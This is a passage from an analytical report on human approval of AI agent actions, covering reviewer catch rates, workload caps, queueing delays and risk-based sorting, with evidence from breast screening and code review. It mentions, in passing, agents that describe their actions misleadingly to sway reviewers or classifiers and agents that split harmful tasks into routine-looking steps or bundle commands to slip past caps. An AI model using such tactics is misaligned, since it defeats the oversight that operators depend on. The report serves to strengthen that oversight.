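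Other studies provide less evidence about catch rates. In the 14 coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants noticed security problems that the task had not mentioned. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code that 32 practitioners reviewed, but chose not to count how many faults the practitioners found. Participants spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-written, but it is unclear whether this helped them catch more faults.

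Of these experiments, only Yan's varied how much people had to review, comparing 18 prompts with 10, and none lasted as long as a working day. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites older research suggesting that people should review no more than 200 lines of code an hour, and that reviewers detect fewer defects in large changes.

### When a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines heavier loads over a longer period. It tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per developer. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 to 44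 per active developer each month.

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing a typical one would have taken 18 minutes instead of 10, so each reviewer's hours would have grown by much more than the number of pull requests they handled.

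Reviewers did not keep up with the extra work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and quick approvals and automated tools absorbed most of the extra work. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

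Reviewers at the company were about as likely to review an AI-written pull request as any other of similar size by the same developer in the same month. In open-source AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that had no sign of AI use, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

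At the company that doubled its output, the decline in human review did not lead to an obvious rise in faults. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change to the shared code fell slightly.

Reverts are an imperfect measure of missed faults because they count only those that somebody notices and decides to undo. Developers may repair a fault with another change instead, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but the researchers could not tell which code each fix repaired.

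The share of faults that people notice may also have changed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pull requests originally contained a serious fault, and developers noticed and reverted half of them. If that number then rose to 30, but developers reverted only a third because fewer people had read the code, the revert rate would still be 10 per 1,000. Hospital records have the same weakness when they include only the errors that someone noticed.

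The actual number of faults may have stayed flat, either because automated reviews caught the faults that people no longer caught or because human reviews had never caught many serious ones. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### How far does the older evidence apply?

Harmful proposals are probably rare, like cancers in breast screening, so the radiology evidence applies better than the evidence from air traffic control, where controllers must keep acting to prevent conflicts. Some of the new experiments are less realistic because they included too many unsafe requests. Reviewers caught 76 percent of unsafe requests when half were unsafe, but they would probably catch a smaller share in an ordinary queue, because people miss targets more often when they are rare. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to real conditions.

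Approvers get uneven feedback on what they miss. They may learn at once that an agent has deleted a database but never find out that it leaked a password. The air traffic evidence applies less well to this problem, because software at en route centres detects losses of separation immediately. Radiology is a closer match, since a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, if at all. Organisations could provide some of the missing feedback. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with deliberately incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they can take effect.

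Radiologists and controllers train for years, while anyone who uses an agent can approve its actions, so the evidence from radiology and air traffic control is less applicable here. Expert readers stay accurate over 200 mammograms, but untrained people might not do the same with 200 prompts. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in the coding experiment suggests that choosing or training reviewers could matter more than limiting how much they review.

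Like screening readers, approvers can take as long as they like over each decision. In principle, this makes the breast screening evidence more applicable, including the finding that compulsory breaks add little when people control their own pace. But in the results so far, English screening readers' cancer detection barely changed over 200 cases, while the testers' refusals fell by more than two-thirds after 50 prompts. Part of that drop may be due to differences between the testers who got that far and those who didn't. If the rest is real, control over pace may not help people who have stopped reading the prompts.

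The items in an approval queue vary much more than mammograms do. Within a few minutes, an approver might see a small file edit, a database command and an email to a customer. Checking 50 prompts properly could take five minutes or all day, so numerical limits from radiology are less applicable. Air traffic control is a better guide on this point, because the number of aircraft is also a poor measure of a controller's workload.

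An agent may also describe its actions misleadingly, intentionally or not. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they cannot lead it to allow a dangerous action. The classifier did worse on unauthorised actions when it could see the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. People can be persuaded too. When participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted a wrong answer, they often justified their decision by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

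Radiologists rarely face this problem, because X-rays don't come with an argument that the patient is healthy. Controllers sometimes do, because a pilot can mistakenly report seeing another aircraft. The evidence from radiology and air traffic control therefore applies less well to agent approvals, especially the evidence that people miss less when they slow down. A radiologist with more time can examine the image more closely, but an approver might spend the extra time reading the agent's argument for going ahead.

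## What would a cap cost in an AI agent approval queue?

No organisation seems to have published what a workload cap on agent approvals cost it, so the costs have to come from arithmetic. They depend mostly on what happens to the overflow, the requests beyond the cap. The basic relationship is

problems caught = problems arriving × share that reaches a reviewer × catch rate at that workload.

In an invented example, a company's agents make 400 requests a day, 4 of them harmful. Four staff reviewers handle 100 requests each and catch 60 percent of the harmful ones, so they stop 4 × 0.60 = 2.4 a day. That catch rate may be too high, since Anthropic's testers stopped only 14 percent of the dangerous commands they saw.

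### When the overflow goes through unseen

Suppose the company caps each reviewer at 50 requests a day, and the lighter load raises the catch rate to 80 percent. The reviewers now see half of the queue. If the system approves the other half without review, the reviewers stop 4 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 1.6 harmful actions a day. Although they catch a larger share of the harmful actions they see, four more get through in a five-day week than without the cap.

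The same comparison works for any cap. Cutting the load from v requests to c leaves people reviewing a share c/v of the queue. If H(v) and H(c) are the catch rates at those loads, and nobody sorts the requests by risk, the cap raises the total caught only when

H(c) / H(v) > v / c.

Halving the load therefore helps only if it more than doubles the catch rate, which is impossible if reviewers already catch at least half of the harmful requests. The company's reviewers catch 60 percent, so they would have to catch more than 120 percent. With a milder cap of 80 requests each, they would catch as many harmful requests as they do now if their catch rate rose to 75 percent.

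Large improvements in review quality can fail this test. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the clearest display caught 1.7 times as many unsafe requests as people with the simplest one, but they spent twice as long on each request. If requests that a reviewer had no time for were approved without review, a reviewer with fixed hours who switched from the simplest display to the clearest would stop roughly a sixth fewer unsafe requests.

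A catch rate that falls during a session does not justify a cap of this kind either. Stopping Anthropic's testers at 50 prompts, for example, would not have changed their earlier decisions and would have lost the few catches they made later. The cap would help only if a lighter load changed how people reviewed the first 50 prompts, or if a rest restored their attention for the next batch.

A cap can raise the total when reviewers are badly overloaded. Suppose the catch rate falls in a straight line as the load grows, from 80 percent at 50 requests to 60 percent at 100. A reviewer with a load of w requests then catches harmful ones in proportion to

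w × (1 − 0.004w),

which is highest at 125 requests a day, where the catch rate is 50 percent. The company's reviewers are below that point, so any cap on them would lose catches. But if the agents made 800 requests a day, 8 of them harmful, each reviewer would face 200 and catch only 20 percent. Together they would stop 1.6. With a cap of 125 they would see five-eighths of the queue, catch half of the harmful requests in it and stop 2.5, even though 300 requests a day went through unseen. The straight line is a guess, and nobody has measured the real curve for agent approvals.

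### Hiring more reviewers

If the company keeps the cap of 50 and hires four more reviewers, people again review every request and stop 4 × 1 × 0.80 = 3.2 harmful actions a day. That is 0.8 more than without the cap, for four extra reviewer-days, so each additional catch takes five reviewer-days and costs $2,000 at an assumed $400 a day. That price looks low if harmful actions tend to destroy customer data, but high if most of them misplace a file that someone can restore. The cap on radiologists' shifts seemed to take more work, at 12 to 17 extra shifts for each detected error avoided, though that figure left out errors the hospital never found.

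The company could instead use the new reviewers for double review. With eight people and no cap, two would review each request independently, and each person would review 100. If their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent of the harmful requests, slightly more than with the cap. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both would tend to miss the same deceptive requests. Double review would match the cap if the second reviewer caught half of the harmful requests the first missed. It would probably produce more false alarms, because either reviewer could raise one. A manager who can afford to halve everyone's load should compare the two options before choosing the cap.

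### The cost of waiting

Instead of approving the overflow, the system can make agents wait. Even a cap that leaves reviewers able to keep up can cause long delays. If requests arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, and one reviewer works through them in order at an average of μ an hour with widely varying review times, the average time from request to decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

With 15 requests coming in an hour, a reviewer who can handle 20 an hour answers each one an average of 12 minutes after it arrives. If a throughput cap slows the reviewer to 16 an hour, the average rises to an hour. Only 45 seconds of the increase is extra review time. The rest is waiting, because the reviewer's spare capacity has dropped from five requests an hour to one, so a burst of requests takes much longer to clear. Similarly, when aircraft are held on the ground, a small cut in capacity near the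 limit causes a disproportionate delay.

The formula gives a long-run average delay, which a queue this close to its limit takes days to reach. If the reviewer started each day with an empty queue, the average delay over eight hours would be a little under half an hour. At 15 reviews an hour or fewer, the delay has no stable average and keeps growing as long as requests keep coming.

Sharing a queue removes much of the delay without adding staff. The table compares four reviewers with separate queues that each receive 15 requests an hour to the same four taking the next request from a shared queue that receives 60 an hour.

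| Reviews per person per hour | Average time, separate queues | Average time, shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 16 | 60 minutes | 17 minutes |

With separate queues, one reviewer can be idle while another has a backlog. A shared queue prevents that, although reviewers lose the advantage of knowing one team's work well.

An idle agent costs little, but its user may be waiting too. Many Claude Code users have turned off approval prompts that took only a moment to answer, and an hour's wait would give people a stronger reason to do so. If the delay drives users to automatic approval, their requests will again go unreviewed, and the company may not count them as such.

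### Choosing a rule for the overflow

Letting requests wait works for a busy hour, but not when more arrive every day than reviewers can handle. At the invented company, a cap of 50 leaves 200 requests unreviewed each day. After a five-day week, 1,000 are waiting, and the reviewers would need another week to clear them even if no new ones arrived. The table compares ways of handling the 200 daily requests, assuming that people catch 80 percent of the harmful requests they see.

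| What happens to the other 200 requests | Harmful actions stopped by reviewers each day | Harmful actions carried out each day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, so people review them | 2.4 | 1.6 | None |
| Approved unseen | 1.6 | 2.4 | More harm than without a cap |
| Wait | 1.6 | 0.4, with 2 more undecided | A backlog that grows by 200 a day |
| Refused unseen | 1.6 | 0.4 | 198 harmless requests blocked |
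| Reviewed by four new staff | 3.2 | 0.8 | Twice the payroll |
| Never made, because agents ask half as often | 1.6 | 0.4 | Some work undone or done another way |

Automatic refusal takes up users' time. If each of the 198 blocked requests delays a user by ten minutes, the company loses 33 hours a day, slightly more than four extra reviewers would work. Refusals can also add to the queue, because the agent may resubmit the request.

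Limiting what agents may ask works well, but the number of harmful requests caught is a misleading measure of its effect. In the last row, the company halves all requests, including harmful ones, so only 2 harmful requests arrive. Reviewers catch 1.6 of them, fewer than the 2.4 they caught without a cap, but the harm that gets through drops by three-quarters. The result can be better still if the company removes mainly harmless requests. For example, an agent that works on an isolated copy of the files may not need permission for each routine edit. If 200 harmless requests were removed this way, reviewers would see all 4 harmful ones among the remaining 200 and stop 3.2, as many as with twice the staff. The company has to make those edits harmless, however, because letting the agent make them on the live system without asking would be the same as approving them unseen.

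### An intake cap on research papers

Computer science conferences have begun to cap submissions because of AI-written work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference on the mathematics of computation, allows each author at most five submissions for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to generate papers on important problems without understanding them. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They wanted to keep the number low enough for the programme committee to discuss papers properly.

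STOC received 1,665 papers under the cap, about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. The total might have been higher without the cap, but the conference adopted several other new rules at the same time, so nobody can say how many papers the cap kept out. It clearly did not hold the total near its old level. The cap limits only how many papers each person submits, so the total can still grow if more people submit.

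The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, limits each author to 20 papers for 2027. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded that number the year before. The organisers think a much lower limit would have been defensible, but they worried about junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions for 2027 at 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

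ICLR's other limit is closer to sorting by risk. An author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20 percent of the 2026 submissions were papers like this. The organisers rejected a quarter of them without full review, and those fully reviewed were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The limit therefore applies to papers that take up reviewers' time without adding any reviewers. The organisers acknowledge that it also tempts qualified reviewers to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in.

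Users of AI agents could get round a cap just as easily. If each agent may make 20 requests a day, a user can start a second agent. If the limit applies to the user, the agent can put ten commands into one script and ask once, which leaves the reviewer with fewer requests that are each harder to judge. A team-wide limit avoids the extra agents, but one busy agent could use up everyone's allowance. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that the conference's five-paper limit might similarly hurt students whose adviser is very active. STOC lets authors ask for an exception if they can justify it.

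STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. Fortnow expects this to make submitting somewhat harder for people who generate papers from a few prompts. An approval queue could ask the user, not the agent, to state briefly why a high-stakes action is necessary. Requests would then take human time to make as well as to review, so they could not multiply as freely as agents can.

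### Sending people the riskiest requests

Approving the overflow unseen does much less damage if the overflow is mostly safe. Suppose software ranks the company's 400 requests by risk and sends the riskiest half to reviewers, and that this half contains 90 percent of the harmful requests. With the cap of 50 each, reviewers stop 4 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 2.9 harmful requests a day, up from 2.4 without a cap, without the company hiring anyone.

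If s is the share of harmful requests that the software sends to people, the cap breaks even when s × H(c) = H(v). Here the break-even share is 0.60/0.80, or 75 percent. A random half of all requests would contain 50 percent of the harmful ones, so the software has to do much better than chance. The reviewers also have to improve. If their catch rate stayed at 60 percent despite the lighter load, they would stop only 2.2 harmful requests, slightly fewer than before.

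Breast screening shows how well sorting can work. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, ran a commercial program on 122,969 past examinations from Norway, in which radiologists had found 752 cancers without the program's help. The researchers calculated how many of those cancers would have reached a radiologist if people had read only the examinations with the highest risk scores. The last two columns, calculated from their results, show how much readers' catch rate would have to rise, in relative terms, to make up for the cancers in the unread examinations.

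| Share of examinations read | Detected cancers among them | Rise needed with sorting | Rise needed with a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 735 (98%) | 2% | 100% |
| 30% | 719 (96%) | 5% | 233% |
| 10% | 653 (87%) | 15% | 900% |

With sorting this good, readers barely have to improve for a cap to break even. The table somewhat overstates how well the software sorts, because it counts only cancers that radiologists had detected. Screening missed another 205 cancers that were found later, and the software may have given low scores to some of those too.

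Operators choose how much work to save when they set the threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* attributes published workload reductions, which range from about 38 to 63 percent, to this choice. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one modelled setting cut the work by 44 percent and missed one cancer that routine reading had found. A more cautious setting cut it by 37 percent and missed none.

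Software can sort agents' actions too. If the quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier performed as it did in Anthropic's tests, it would send the invented company's reviewers about 37 requests a day, and those requests would contain over 90 percent of the harm. But the tests included few real unauthorised actions. An agent can also, deliberately or by accident, split a harmful task into steps that each look routine, whereas cancers don't change their appearance in response to the software.

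### The Swedish screening trial

The best measured example of reducing reviewers' workload by sorting cases is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7 percent of examinations in that group.

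The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The table combines data from both papers with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

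| | Standard screening | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, and screening detected 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Recalling women more readily can't explain this result, because it would also have increased false alarms.

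The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. Their rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the trial narrowly met its main goal, but it did not establish a reduction.

Screening with AI support detected 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer emerged in the following two years. Because the women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Many of the extra cancers detected would therefore probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed. It also raises the measured catch rate, which counts only cancers that screening found or that surfaced within two years.

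MASAI did not test a workload cap, because it set no limit on how much any radiologist read. The radiologists could have spent the time they saved on other work. The trial changed the number of readings, but radiologists also saw the risk scores, and the program marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations after they had finished their own reading. The trial therefore can't separate the benefit of sorting from the benefit of those marks.

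The invented company would also have trouble copying the trial because it has only one review per request. The Swedish programme saved work by dropping the second reading of low-risk examinations, and at least one radiologist still read every woman's images. The company could reduce its workload only by leaving some requests unreviewed. Evidence for leaving cases unread comes mainly from simulations on old images, such as the Norwegian one. MASAI gives more direct support for having someone look at every request and a colleague also check the riskiest few.

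Other screening programmes have reported similar gains without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women while readers' workload fell by a third. Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that sorting consistently halves radiologists' workload, but that replacing the second reader with software may just move the work to the people who settle disagreements. MASAI largely avoided this, with 2,023 consensus meetings in the AI group and 1,958 in the other. An approval queue could have the same problem if reviewers sent a senior colleague every request that the software flagged.

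### Does sorting leave a harder list?

When software removes the easy cases, the remaining ones take more effort. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to a plan for software to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would see a larger share of complex and subtle images, which could tire them and lead to more errors. They might also lose their sense of what a normal image looks like, because regularly seeing normal cases helps them stay confident in calling an image normal.

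Nash and colleagues raise this concern but do not measure it, though arithmetic supports part of it. If the company's riskiest 200 requests take twice as long to review as the average request, a cap of 50 each does not reduce the reviewers' workload. Their catch rate might then stay at 60 percent, and the company would stop fewer harmful actions than it did without the cap. Yan's experiment with simulated errands found a similar effect. Software cut the number of prompts by 44 percent, but people spent longer on each one, so their total reviewing time fell by only about 17 percent. A cap on a sorted queue should therefore limit reviewing time or expected effort, because a request limit that suited the unsorted queue may be too high for the sorted one.

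A change in reviewers' calibration could also help. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and sorting raises the harmful share of the company's queue from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. The MASAI researchers were counting on this effect. They showed radiologists the risk scores partly to make them less inclined to recall women in the low-risk group and less inclined to dismiss findings in the high-risk group. But a reviewer who knows that the software rated a request safe may barely look at it.

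MASAI's overall results suggest that any such losses were smaller than the gains, but they don't settle the objection about harder lists, because the radiologists in the trial still read many easy examinations. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told the trade publication AuntMinnie that the team is now running the same software on the control group's images. Allegretto writes in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that this will allow a comparison of radiologists' errors on low-risk and high-risk examinations with and without AI. The team is still assessing whether the method is cost-effective.

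Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, or mixing some normal images back into the list. They also propose that radiologists report a random selection of the images that the software has called normal, to check that it still works. Approval queues could do the same, but random checks are slow to turn up rare problems. The half of the company's queue that the software clears contains 0.4 harmful requests a day. If reviewers recheck 10 of those 200 requests each day, their sample will include a harmful one about every 50 working days on average. If the software deteriorated until it sorted no better than chance, there would still be a 13 percent chance that the next 20 working days of rechecks included no harmful requests.

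Planted test requests would give an answer much sooner. The company could give the software 100 requests known to be harmful, with their effects blocked, and count how many reach a person. At the invented company's catch rates, a count below 75 would mean that the cap was letting through more harm than it prevented, if the test requests were as hard to recognise as real ones.
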